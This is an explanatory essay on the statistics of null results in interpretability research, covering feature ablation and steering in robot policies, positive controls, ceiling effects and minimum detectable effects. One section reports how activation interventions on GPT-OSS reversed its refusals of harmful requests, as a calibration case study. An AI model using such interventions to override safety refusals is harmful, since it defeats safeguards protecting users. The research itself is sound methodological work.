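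π0.5 behaves quite differently. It has a separate network for generating movements, called the action expert. At most of the expert's layers, 40% or more of the combinations cut success by at least 50 points. The researchers call such features kill switches, and in the first version of the paper about 70% of them, across all the policies, represent objects such as bowls, cabinets and mugs.

Five episodes are enough to show effects that large. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in two or fewer of five episodes less than 1% of the time, so chance cannot explain why so many combinations collapsed. If an ablation lowered the true rate to 50%, the policy would still succeed in all five episodes only 3% of the time. The X-VLA null results are therefore good evidence that most of the features tested in that model don't have effects as large as those common in π0.5.

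### One feature edited in two places

The way the researchers made the edit may explain part of that contrast. Each layer of these networks adds its output to a running total of activations, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In the first version of the paper, some of the π0.5 ablations edited the whole stream at a layer. Removing the features for "put" this way lowered success from 100% to 5% on the Goal suite and to zero on the Object suite. In another test, removing a single feature lowered success from 90% to zero.

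The researchers then restricted the edit to the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. With this edit, removing two to five features made no significant difference (mean change +3.3 points, p = 0.975). They concluded that the earlier edit had disrupted the residual stream and inflated the effects, and that the policy compensates for the missing features through redundant representations.

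A simpler explanation for the null result is that the edit never removed the information about "put". Editing one MLP's output leaves in place whatever earlier layers have already written to the residual stream, which may include that information. If so, the policy had no loss to compensate for, and the result would count as a failed intervention. The p-value cannot distinguish this explanation from compensation.

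The first version illustrates π0.5's sensitivity with rollouts that used the full-stream edit. One of these rollouts came from layer 8, where 40% of combinations failed completely. Comparing policies fairly would require making the edit at the same point in each.

### How much five episodes can hide

If an ablation lowers the true success rate to r, the chance of five successes in five episodes is r⁵. A drop from 100% to 90% would therefore appear as "zero effect" 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A drop to 95% would do so 77% of the time, and a drop to 80% would do so 33% of the time. With five episodes per condition, Fisher's test reaches significance only if successes fall from five to one or none (p = 0.048 for one).

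High zero-effect rates can thus hide many small losses. For X-VLA, however, the mean changes limit how large those losses can be, because each mean covers hundreds of cells. Total failures make up 2.7% of the X-VLA combinations and alone lower the average by 2.7 points, but the average loss over the four suites is about 2.1 points. The remaining 97% of combinations must therefore have gained slightly on average, so widespread losses of ten points are unlikely.

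Losses of a point or two are harder to rule out. The 2,480 combinations include about 62 for each task, and all 62 presumably share one baseline. Any error in that baseline shifts all of those comparisons, so thousands of ablations do not average it out. The first version's X-VLA baselines used three episodes per task, or 120 in total, which gives their average a standard error of about 1.6 points.

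SmolVLA shows the opposite problem. The researchers describe it as the most sensitive of the five because only 28% of its combinations had no effect. But SmolVLA often fails without any ablation, and a policy that succeeds about half the time rarely gets the same score twice. On LIBERO-10, its normal success rate is 41%, and two five-episode cells with that true rate would match only about 25% of the time. The features in its action expert had a zero-effect rate of 20% and a mean change of +0.8 points, roughly what features that do nothing would produce. On the Object suite, no combination matched its baseline, yet the mean loss was only 3.9 points. The mean loss of 17.7 points on the Spatial suite is better evidence of real effects.

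The researchers note that the zero-effect rate does not follow the width of a policy's internal representation. Across the five policies, it follows the normal success rate much more closely. The two least successful policies and π0.5 have the lowest rates, and the two most successful have the highest. Five policies are too few to establish a relationship, but small cells would produce this pattern even if all five were equally redundant. The share of total failures is a better guide to sensitivity because five successes seldom become none by chance. On that measure, π0.5 is the most sensitive and SmolVLA is third.

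### Redundancy and self-repair

The redundancy explanation does have good precedents in language models. Suppose that a model answers correctly when the right answer scores higher than the best wrong answer, which has a score of 2. Component A adds 4 to the right answer's score and component B adds 1, for a total of 5. There are two ways in which the model could survive the loss of A:

1. B was already contributing enough. If B normally adds 4 instead of 1, removing A lowers the total from 8 to 4, which still beats 2. B does exactly what it did before. This is plain redundancy.
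2. B changes what it does. With A's output missing from the residual stream, B receives a different input and raises its contribution from 1 to 4. The total falls only from 5 to 4. This is self-repair.

In the second case, A's direct effect on the answer is 4, but the total effect of removing it is only 1, because B makes up the other 3. An ablation measures the total effect. Someone looking only at the model's answers would see no change in either case.

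In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed those heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little to the answer, had started copying the name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

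McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour at the level of whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when an earlier layer is missing. The models developed these backups even though they were trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training and so would encourage backups.

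Both studies measured how other components responded to the ablation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* gives less direct evidence, from π0.5. Removing two to five features had no detectable effect, but amplifying features to 7 times their natural strength lowered success by 14%, and amplifying them to 15 times lowered it by 51%. Redundancy would explain this, because a backup can replace a missing signal but cannot cancel an excessive one. But a large enough change in almost any direction might disrupt a policy that must control an arm to within a millimetre. Amplifying random directions by the same amount would show how much of the damage is specific to these features.

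Another experiment removed directions found by linear probes. The probes predicted the robot's movements almost perfectly from the policy's activations (R² of 97–98%), and removing their directions made the rollouts fail. One would expect this if many features share the information about movement, so that removing a few leaves enough behind. Neither experiment shows a backup taking over. Showing that would require recording the other components' output with and without the feature.

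### Separating redundancy from low power

Running more episodes would reveal small losses, but not the role of a fully redundant feature. Lowering the minimum detectable effect to about ten points takes 200 episodes per condition. Testing all 2,480 X-VLA combinations this way would take 496,000 ablated episodes, more than the 394,000 reported for the entire study.

Testing a random sample would take far fewer episodes. The researchers could randomly pick 20 of the combinations that showed no effect and run 200 new episodes of each with the feature removed and 200 with it intact. If the episodes are independent, the minimum detectable effect for the average over all 20 would be about two percentage points. That would be enough to tell whether "zero effect" usually hides a modest loss, though partial redundancy could also produce a small loss.

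Removing several features at once tests redundancy more directly, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose that five features are independent and that removing any one lowers the success rate from 100% to 96%. After each single ablation, a five-episode cell would still show five successes about 82% of the time. Removing all five would lower the success rate by nearly 20 points. The features would then look redundant, even though the drop came from their separate effects adding up.

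If components are redundant, removing them together should reduce performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Kousar and Zia could make that comparison for their image classifier because they had 50,000 images, enough to estimate the effect of removing a single block precisely. For robot policies, the researcher would first need to run many more episodes with single features removed. She would also need to remove random groups of features of the same size, as Li and Subramani do.

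The largest groups tested in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* are whole layers. Setting the activations at any one of X-VLA's 24 layers to zero reduced success to zero on every suite. Dispensable layers therefore can't explain why X-VLA tolerates single-feature ablations. The result is only weak evidence about which features compensate for each other, because zeroing a layer's activations also erases what all the earlier layers have passed on.

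### Steering a feature instead of removing it

If other components fill in for a missing feature (self-repair), ablation understates what the feature can do. Researchers can therefore try the opposite intervention, steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations, and check whether a behaviour appears. This can reveal effects that ablation misses, because components that fill in for a missing feature will not necessarily counteract an added one.

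Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, use steering to study how the language model Gemma-3-4B represents its usual assistant persona, the characters that it plays and the characters in stories that it writes. They argue that statistics on when a feature is active identify only correlates, while steering shows causal relationships. Their edit is

x ← x + α · m · d

where x is the activation, d is the feature's decoder direction, m is the highest activation that the feature reached in their dataset, and α is either 2 or −2. They generated 72 steered responses per feature and had another language model compare them with unsteered ones. They kept a feature only if the effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 responses in two or more of six groups, defined by the type of prompt and the direction of steering.

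One feature at layer 9 is active in every story sample but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations. Adding it made the writing more literary and the characters deeper. Subtracting it brought back the assistant's usual manner, often with an introductory remark before the story. Ablating it would have changed nothing in about 96% of ordinary conversations, because it was already off.

However, subtracting a direction is a much stronger intervention than ablating a feature. Ablation removes the feature's strength at each token, which is often zero, while steering with α = −2 subtracts twice the feature's peak strength at every token. Another of the layer 9 features is active on only 1–3% of tokens, so ablating it would leave the other tokens unchanged, while steering alters all of them. Steering also pushes the activations past the point where the feature is absent, to the equivalent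 of a negative strength, which an SAE feature never has in normal running.

Steering is also a sufficiency test, so it leaves open what a feature does when the model runs normally. Danilov and colleagues found four features that make the assistant appear when amplified. For example, instead of playing a character, the model starts commenting on how it would play one. Yet these features are not mainly active when the assistant is speaking, and one is active only when the model is about to begin a story. Their activity suggests that they do something other than produce the assistant's ordinary voice, though a researcher who relied on steering alone might have concluded that they produce it.

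Comparing a feature's effect with that of random features at least shows whether steering any feature would have the same effect. Danilov and colleagues made this comparison for a group of narrative features whose suppression brings out the model's assistant persona. They used weaker steering and measured how far the model's internal state moved between its assistant and role-playing states. At the layer where each feature had its greatest effect, the difference in this measure between adding and subtracting the feature was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations larger than for random features.

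Steering and ablation rank the robot policies differently. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that SmolVLA, which had the lowest zero-effect rate under ablation, lost only 3 points when its features were amplified fivefold. When features were suppressed at −3 times their strength, π0.5 lost 84 points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 6. The strength and direction of steering differ between some of the policies, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason to doubt that SmolVLA's low zero-effect rate reflects unusual sensitivity. OpenVLA-OFT's small loss under strong suppression suggests that small cells don't fully explain its many nulls.

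The revised paper also includes a steering test. The researchers recorded how the instruction changes GR00T's activations, then added that difference, at its natural size, to runs that had no instruction. When they added it at layer 2, the policy succeeded in 94% of 100 episodes, compared with 5% for a random change of the same size. The added activations were therefore enough to supply the missing goal. The researchers did not test whether this change could override a competing instruction.

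## Robot paths that change while the task still succeeds

A robot can take a different path to the same goal without changing its success rate, so Jin and colleagues measured the arm's path as well as its success. They tested two policies on LIBERO. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of values, and π0.5 generates continuous movements.

### Ranking features by events

The SAE for one layer of OpenVLA has 32,768 features, far too many to test in rollouts, so Jin and colleagues ranked them first. They began with an algorithm that finds the fewest points on the hand's path that, joined by straight lines, stay close to that path. These points, called keyframes, fall where the path bends, for instance when the arm comes down to grasp something. They then grouped similar keyframes from different rollouts of a task into events and kept the events that occur in at least half of the rollouts.

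They then looked for features whose activation changes at those events. For a keyframe at time t, they compared the feature's activation z over eleven time steps with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. The score for a template q is

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ)), with δ running from −5 to 5

Each template sums to zero, so a feature with constant activation scores zero, however strong that activation is. The researchers averaged the scores over keyframes, rollouts and events to get the "event-aligned" ranking. They compared it with two rankings by average activation, one near events and one over the whole task. They also drew random features from those active in at least one rollout.

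For each suite, they tested the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three at each layer of π0.5. They set one feature at a time to zero for the whole episode and ran five rollouts per task. The table shows average success rates. For π0.5, the ranges cover four layers of the action expert and four of the vision-language stream, which processes the images and instruction.

| Where the feature is | No ablation | Event-aligned features | Features most active over the task | Random features |
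|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language stream | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

### A few strong features, small changes and collapse

In OpenVLA, the top three event-aligned features account for nearly all of the 19-point loss. Switching off the most active features lowered success by only about 4 points, so the timing of a feature's activity helped predict its importance. In a separate test, features chosen for an event in one task lowered success on that task by 17.8 points and on a different task by 17.3, so the effect was not specific to one task. These features probably support movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

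The small changes in success for π0.5's vision-language stream are fairly good evidence against large average effects. Each average covers 600 rollouts, so its margin of error is about 2 percentage points if the rollouts are independent. The worst average loss was 2.8 points, so a true average loss above 5 points is unlikely. A single feature in one suite has only 50 rollouts, so the minimum detectable effect there is about 16 points.

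These null results also don't show that the stream is dispensable. When Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 random features together at layer 0, success on the Goal suite fell from 98% to 8%. The same test at layer 16 had almost no effect, but an edit there has little chance to affect the robot's movements. The action expert reads from each layer of the stream separately, and an edit after layer 16 can change only what it reads from the layer that follows.

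In the action expert, zeroing almost any highly ranked feature made the policy collapse, whichever ranking the researchers used. Zeroing most randomly chosen features did much less damage. The collapse recurred on new starting states and with two newly trained SAEs, so it is not specific to one SAE.

The random features are an imperfect comparison, though, because removing a highly active feature pushes the activations further than removing one that is nearly always off. To control for this, the researchers reduced one top feature per task to 60% of its strength at layer 17 and pushed the activations equally far in other directions. Success fell from 99% to 77% when they reduced the feature, and to 89% when they pushed along a direction chosen by the same ranking from 64 random ones. The size of the push may therefore explain almost half of the loss in that test.

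### How far the arm moved

To measure changes in the robot's path, Jin and colleagues compared each OpenVLA episode with zeroed features on the Spatial suite to an unaltered episode from the same starting state. They made 250 comparisons for event-aligned features and 250 for random ones. Zeroing event-aligned features moved the hand's path 5.37 cm more than zeroing random features did (95% interval 4.69 to 6.09).

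Failed episodes probably account for part of that difference, since an arm that misses the bowl may end up far from its usual path. But when both the ablated and the unaltered episode succeeded, the arm's path still deviated by a mean of 4.47 cm for event-aligned features and 1.84 cm for random ones. A null result on success therefore did not mean that the arm's behaviour was unchanged.

Random features are the baseline here because a deviation can't be negative and almost any edit will move the path a little, so comparing the deviation with zero would make every feature look important. In successful pairs, the deviation is 2.6 cm larger than with random features. This difference has no reported interval, and it compares different sets of episodes because each group includes only its own successes. Some of the difference may also reflect a larger push, as in the action expert.

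Amplifying a feature can change a robot's movement without making the task fail. When the researchers multiplied one action-expert feature by 1.5, π0.5 lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and succeeded in all 30 episodes. Amplifying another feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm on a different task, and π0.5 succeeded in all 20 episodes. The researchers screened twelve features and these two stood out, so the estimates are probably somewhat inflated. The first feature came from the random sample, which suggests that the rankings miss some features that affect movement.

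Jin and colleagues later tested other features on 30 starting states that they had not used before. One was feature 21 in the action expert, on the task "put the bowl on the stove":

| Strength of feature 21 | Change in the bowl's highest point (95% interval) | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm (−14.5 to −13.7) | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm (−0.9 to 0.0) | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unaltered) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
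| 1.5 | +0.9 cm (0.4 to 1.5) | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm (0.1 to 1.1) | 30 of 30 |

Counting successes would reveal only the collapse at zero strength. Amplifying the feature to 1.5 times its normal strength also made the robot lift the bowl 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature by the same factor did. Amplifying a feature chosen for a milk-carton task made the robot lift the carton higher than it did with no edit, but no higher than amplifying a random feature did.

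### An interval that limits the effect

Feature 21 adjusts a lift that the robot was already going to make. To test whether it could also start a lift, the researchers replaced the instruction with one that didn't involve handling objects. Even without amplification, the robot put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 episodes, perhaps as a learned default. Amplifying feature 21 lowered the average lift by 4.1 cm (95% interval 1.1 to 7.1).

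This result does not by itself show that feature 21 specifically suppresses lifting. The researchers also amplified ten matched random features from each starting state, and these lowered the lift by about 4.7 cm on average. The effect of feature 21 differed from that average by +0.6 cm, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +2.3 cm.

The interval includes zero, so this is a null result, but it also limits how large the effect can be. Under the normal instruction, switching feature 21 off lowered the bowl's highest point by 14 cm, so a full lift is at least that high. An average gain of 2.3 cm is only about a sixth of that 14 cm. This is good evidence that amplifying feature 21 does not reliably make the robot lift the bowl.

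The data don't rule out smaller effects. The feature could still cause a full lift in one episode out of six, or raise the bowl by the 0.9 cm seen under the normal instruction. Whether the null result is strong enough depends on the equivalence margin, the largest effect the researcher agrees in advance to treat as negligible. This interval would fit within a margin of 3 cm but not one of 1 cm.

### Why a graded outcome needs fewer episodes

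A bowl in the middle of the plate and a bowl on its rim both score as successes, and a near miss scores the same as a robot that never moved. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) discuss the same habit in medicine, where researchers turn measurements such as blood pressure into yes-or-no categories although the analysis does not require it.

Suppose that a robot leaves the bowl 4 cm from the plate's centre on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that an ablation increases the average to 4.5 cm. The researcher can compare the distances directly or count how many bowls land within a cutoff. To detect the change with 80% power at the 5% level, she needs:

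| Outcome | Before | After | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 4.0 cm | 4.5 cm | 63 |
| Success if within 5.3 cm | 90% | 79% | 150 |
| Success if within 6.3 cm | 99% | 96% | 560 |

The ablation has the same effect on the robot in every row. With the looser cutoff, nearly all bowls succeed before and after the ablation, so only the few that cross 6.3 cm provide evidence.

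For small effects on a normally distributed measurement, a success score keeps a share of the information equal to

φ(c)² / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the success rate, c is the cutoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations and φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve there. The share is 64% when p is 50%, which agrees with the loss of about a third of the data cited in *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples*, a guide for personality researchers. When p is 90%, the share falls to 34%, and at 99% it is only 7%. Success rates are therefore least informative for the policies that work best.

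For feature 21, the interval at 1.5 times normal strength implies that the change in lift varies between matched pairs of episodes with a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm. With that much variation, detecting a true change of 1 cm would take about 18 pairs. Detecting a drop in success from 100% to 97% would take about 240 pairs, because McNemar's test needs at least six losses to reach significance. If the true success rate did not change at all, comparing success rates would not reveal the higher lift, however many episodes were run.

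*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) used existing robot data to measure how many fewer trials are needed to compare two policies when attempts earn partial credit instead of being scored only on success. Partial credit gave each attempt one of six to eight scores, based on how many subtasks the robot completed. Both analyses allowed early stopping. On one simulated task, partial credit separated the policies after 33 trials of each, compared with 169 for success. Across the four simulated tasks where both analyses reached a decision, partial credit needed a total of 99 trials per policy and success needed 440. On a fifth task, neither analysis had reached a decision after 200 trials.

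The saving was smaller on real robots, with 286 trials in total instead of 376. Partial credit helps mainly when attempts fail at different stages. Two complete successes get the same full score, so for a policy that almost always succeeds, a researcher needs a measure that can still vary between successes, such as lift height or path.

### A decision that stays the same while its probability moves

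Counting a classifier's decisions loses information in the same way. In *Beyond the Black Box*, removing 50 relevant features from Gemma's SAE code flipped none of the probe's 10 decisions about whether the agent needs a tool, but it moved the probability by 0.031 on average.

A decision flips only if the probability crosses the threshold, normally 0.5. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.031 would flip about 3% of decisions, and a test of ten decisions would show no flips 73% of the time. Zero flips is therefore the most likely result even though the features affect the probe. On a second model, GPT-OSS, removing only five features shifted the probability by 0.236 and flipped 3 of 10 decisions.

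The probe calculates its probability from a weighted sum of feature strengths, so removing active features with non-zero weights changes the probability unless their contributions cancel. The size of the shift is therefore informative only when compared with the shift from removing random features, and the study gives no figure for this comparison.

The experiment also tested only a monitor's output. The researchers removed the features from the probe's input and reran the probe, but they did not run the language model without those features. Even if every decision by the probe had flipped, the agent might still have called the same tools.

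### When a moved path matters

Task success is the right outcome to measure when the claim is that the robot can complete the task without a feature. If the bowl still reaches the plate, a 4 cm shift in the path is irrelevant to that claim. But researchers often draw the stronger conclusion that the policy does not use the feature. A reliable change in the path contradicts that conclusion, even if the change has no practical importance.

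Testing a more specific claim requires a more specific measurement. If a feature supposedly controls how high the robot lifts a bowl, the relevant outcome is the bowl's height. Jin and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips, and measured the distance from its hand to the chips named in the instruction. This distance is a better test of whether the arm follows instructions than general path deviation, since an arm can take an unusual path to the correct chips.

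A success rate can also miss differences that matter in practice. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven robot policies. Two of them, VLA-JEPA and π0.5, succeeded in about 97% of LIBERO episodes, but π0.5 pushed objects other than the target along paths about 19 times as long on average. On a real table, that extra movement could spill a glass of water.

Graded measures such as smoothness can also mislead. Mai and colleagues warn that a failed policy can look smooth because the robot barely moves, so they also report how often a policy fails with very little motion. This happened in 9.3% of episodes for π0, the least successful of the seven policies.

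A small experiment can be unrepresentative even if its measure is sensitive. *The small trial problem* criticizes surgical trials that base their size on the average change in a continuous score. One trial of back surgery planned for only 15 patients per group because that was enough to detect a 2-point difference in pain. The paper argues that a trial's size should also reflect how varied patients are in practice. Likewise, 18 matched episodes may be enough to detect a 1 cm change in lift but too few to include the rare slip in which the robot needs a gripper signal.

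## Tests checked against effects that should appear

A null result is easier to trust if the same test has detected an effect that is known to exist. This check is called a positive control. If a robot policy still succeeds after a researcher zeroes one feature, she can blank out the camera images and rerun the same tasks for the same number of episodes. If the success rate still doesn't fall, something is wrong with the test.

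Drug regulators face a similar problem when a trial finds that a new drug does as well as an established one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have worked in that trial. Under the US FDA's guidance, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), such a finding counts as evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have told effective treatments from ineffective ones. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before researchers collect data, likewise asks whether a plan includes positive controls and avoids outcomes stuck at their highest or lowest value.

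### Seven refusals that did not reverse

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, describes six measurement failures from one research programme on how language models come to refuse requests. One involved GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson intervened on this reasoning to push the model toward refusing or toward complying. The push toward refusal worked on all 7 harmless requests, while the push toward compliance worked on none of 7 harmful ones. The model's reasoning seemed able to cause a refusal but not to reverse one.

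The bootstrap interval for this result had zero width, which made the result look precise. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed data and measures how much the result varies between them. All the outcomes in each group were the same, so every new sample gave the same result. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit of 43% on the true reversal rate (35% by the exact calculation).

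Testing more requests would have lowered that limit without correcting the conclusion. GPT-OSS refused the harmful requests without any intervention, so its refusal rate was already at its maximum. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and harmful requests score 5 while harmless ones score −1. A push of 3 toward refusal raises the harmless requests to 2, so the model refuses them. The same push toward compliance lowers the harmful requests only to 2, so the model still refuses them. With 700 harmful requests, the push would reverse no refusals, and the upper limit would fall to 0.4%. That limit would be correct for a push of 3, but a push of 6 would reverse every refusal.

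The usual remedy is to use requests that the model refuses about half the time, so that even a small effect can change the outcome. Almost no requests meet this condition for GPT-OSS, because it switches abruptly from complying to refusing as requests become more harmful. Reblitz-Richardson instead varied the strength of the intervention. A strong version reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a replication on the same requests.

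Ten requests are still very few, and the 95% interval for 6 of 10 is 31% to 83%. But even the lower bound of 31% is incompatible with a fixed decision. Chance is also unlikely to explain the change from 0 of 7 to 6 of 10 (Fisher's test, p = 0.035).

### Outcomes at a ceiling or a floor

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports both a ceiling effect and a floor effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completed a word-copying task correctly 99.5% of the time and got all 200 addition problems wrong. No ablation can lower a score of zero, and a score near 100%, like the robots' success rates, can hide smaller losses.

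Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Switching off one of the five most influential attention heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, as if the probability had fallen from 44% to 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can easily still be the top choice, so accuracy might not change.

Counting changed answers can also mislead when an intervention pushes the model further toward the answer it already favours. Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction associated with harmfulness and checked how many of 100 replies flipped. None did, although the score behind the replies consistently shifted by more than 2 points. The average score was already negative, at −1.8, and steering pushed it lower, which reinforced the existing replies. Random directions of the same size mostly shrank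 the scores toward zero, and some of them flipped many replies. Counting only flips would have made those random directions seem more important than the harmfulness direction, despite its consistent effect on the score.

### A second outcome and an earlier layer

Sometimes the effects vary erratically instead of staying near zero, and a researcher may suspect a bug. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests that differed in harmfulness, then measured how far the model moved toward or away from refusal. The average change was a clear −0.083 in the language model OLMo-3-7B, but in Llama the changes had no consistent sign, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

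The same intervention should also have changed Llama's moral judgment of the request, and it did so consistently. The copying therefore worked, and the problem was the refusal measure. Llama already refused the harmful requests 83% to 100% of the time, and its results became more erratic as the requests became more severe. BMC Biology asks for checks of this kind, independent of the hypothesis under test, in its *registered reports* guidelines. Such a check can show that an intervention affected the model, but it can't make a saturated outcome informative, so a null result on refusal would still have been no evidence that the copied information was irrelevant to refusing.

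A test can also produce a null result because it intervenes at the wrong layer. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harmful content from Llama's activations at layers 8, 12 and 14, the model moved toward compliance by 0.11 to 0.20. At layer 16 it moved by only 0.014, apparently because the refusal was already determined by then. OLMo still responded strongly at layer 16, so comparing the two models there made Llama's refusals look uniquely hard to reverse. Most of this difference disappeared at layer 12. The earlier layers served as a positive control. Without them, the near-zero result at layer 16 could have been mistaken for evidence that Llama doesn't use the information.

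### Calculating power from saved results

Before running more pairs of requests on Llama, Reblitz-Richardson used the saved results to calculate how much a larger sample would help. For the average change across n matched pairs with standard deviation s, the minimum detectable effect is about

MDE = 2.80 × s/√n

With Llama's standard deviation of 0.31, detecting a change as large as OLMo's 0.083 would take about 110 pairs, and detecting a change of 0.029 would take about 900. Unlike observed power, this calculation lets the analyst choose the effect size.

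The planned analysis estimated the share of the effect carried by part of the activations by dividing the effect of copying that part by the effect of copying all of them. Because Llama's refusals were saturated, the full effect was close to zero, which made the ratio unstable. The interval for the comparison of interest ran from −2.3 to 4.9, although each share should lie between 0 and 1. No feasible number of pairs would have fixed this, so Reblitz-Richardson cancelled the run and turned to interventions that removed harmful content instead of adding it.

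### One effect above the threshold and one below it

A minimum detectable effect (MDE) is also a poor tool for comparing two effects. With 11 pairs of requests, one of Reblitz-Richardson's partial interventions on OLMo exceeded its MDE and a comparison intervention did not. Reblitz-Richardson initially concluded that refusal relies on information outside the part of the activations that represents moral content. With 23 pairs, the difference turned out to be one of degree, since copying only the moral part did change refusal, though less than copying everything.

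The minimum detectable effect (MDE) depends on the sample size. For refusal, it was 0.024 with 23 pairs, which implies about 0.034 with 11 pairs if the variation was the same. Copying the moral part changed refusal by 0.028, which is above the MDE with 23 pairs but below it with 11, even though the model is the same.

Reblitz-Richardson replaced the threshold with a comparison of shares. The moral part reproduced about 34% of the full effect on refusal and 52% of that on moral judgment. It is still uncertain whether those shares truly differ, because the comparison, with 42 pairs, gave 0.21 with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. According to a power table made in advance, 42 pairs would be too few.

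The same mistake is easy to make with ablations. Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 45 of 50 episodes normally, 36 without feature A and 37 without feature B. Fisher's exact test against the normal policy gives p = 0.040 for removing A and p = 0.066 for removing B. The two ablations differ by only one episode, and comparing them directly gives p = 1, so these results don't justify reporting that A matters and B doesn't.

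Biologists often make this mistake too. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that asked whether a treatment affects males and females differently. Only 29% tested that difference directly. Most of the others compared the conclusions for each sex, typically noting that one p-value was below 0.05 and the other wasn't.

*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* discusses a well-known experiment on the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin had a significant effect in a game involving trust (one-tailed p = 0.04) but not in one involving only risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, but they didn't test the difference between the two effects. If the effects had equal standard errors and the second p-value was two-tailed, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.22.

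Huang tested whether the five influential heads in GPT-2 mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. They did, by 0.139 in log-probability, but random groups of heads sometimes showed a gap this large (p = 0.078). In a larger run, the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.27). The heads affect copying, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to it.

### Internal measurements need controls too

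In the graded test on GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how far the model's activations moved along a direction associated with refusal. This was meant to detect changes too small to reverse a decision. As the intervention grew stronger, the activations moved steadily toward compliance, which seemed to confirm the behavioural result.

A later control removed that support, because about one in five random directions, drawn to match the natural variation in the activations, showed at least as much movement as the refusal direction (p = 0.17 to 0.23). The intervention changed the activations, but there was no good evidence that it changed them along the refusal direction in particular. This leaves the count of reversed refusals as the only evidence that the decision can change.

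The random directions are a negative control, which guards against finding an effect where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an experiment in which standard analyses of a brain scan found apparent responses to social images in a dead salmon. It argues that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights.

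In another internal measurement, the positive control failed. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether OLMo's refusal direction lies within a three-dimensional space built from moral directions by scoring how much of the direction falls inside that space. Moral directions left out when building the space served as the positive control and should have scored high. At the point where the model decides whether to refuse, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.56 for random directions, so a low score there could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

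This is probably because the activations at that point vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. In a 15-dimensional space, a random direction typically has an overlap of √(3/15), or 0.45, with any given three-dimensional subspace. If the activations varied equally along 4,000 dimensions, the overlap would be about 0.03, and a real moral direction would stand out easily.

### A positive control in four settings

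*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows how much a positive control can vary within one study. The researchers ran their ablation test at two layers in each of two Pythia language models. After subtracting a feature, they measured the increase in prediction error where the feature's label, its most strongly associated next token, came up, ΔL₁, and everywhere else, ΔL₀. They then calculated

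S = (ΔL₁ − ΔL₀) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL₁ was positive. This tests the difference between the two effects directly, so it avoids the mistake of comparing their significance. But a feature whose removal damages all predictions equally will fail. A null here means that the test found no specific effect on the labelled token, and the feature may still matter to the model in other ways.

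The researchers selected 600 features but could evaluate only 405. Of the rest, 191 had labels that were too rare in the test text. For 118 of these, the label was "send", from the name "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article and never in the test text. The test therefore could not show whether these 191 features had an effect. Counting them as failures would have lowered the pass rate from 45% to 31%.

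For the positive control, the researchers used the gradient of the labelled token's logit, the score the model gives the token before converting scores to probabilities. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises that score fastest. Removing this direction should hurt the prediction of that token more than other predictions. "Wrong sign" in the table means the removal hurt other predictions more.

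| Setting | Features that passed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |

At layer 8 of the smaller model, the test detected every positive control, so the 46% of features that failed there probably lack a specific effect as strong as the controls'. At layer 4, the test missed about a fifth of the controls, so it may also have missed some features with strong effects. But about 79% of features would have passed if each had an effect like its control's, and only 24% did, so poor sensitivity to strong effects explains only a minority of the failures.

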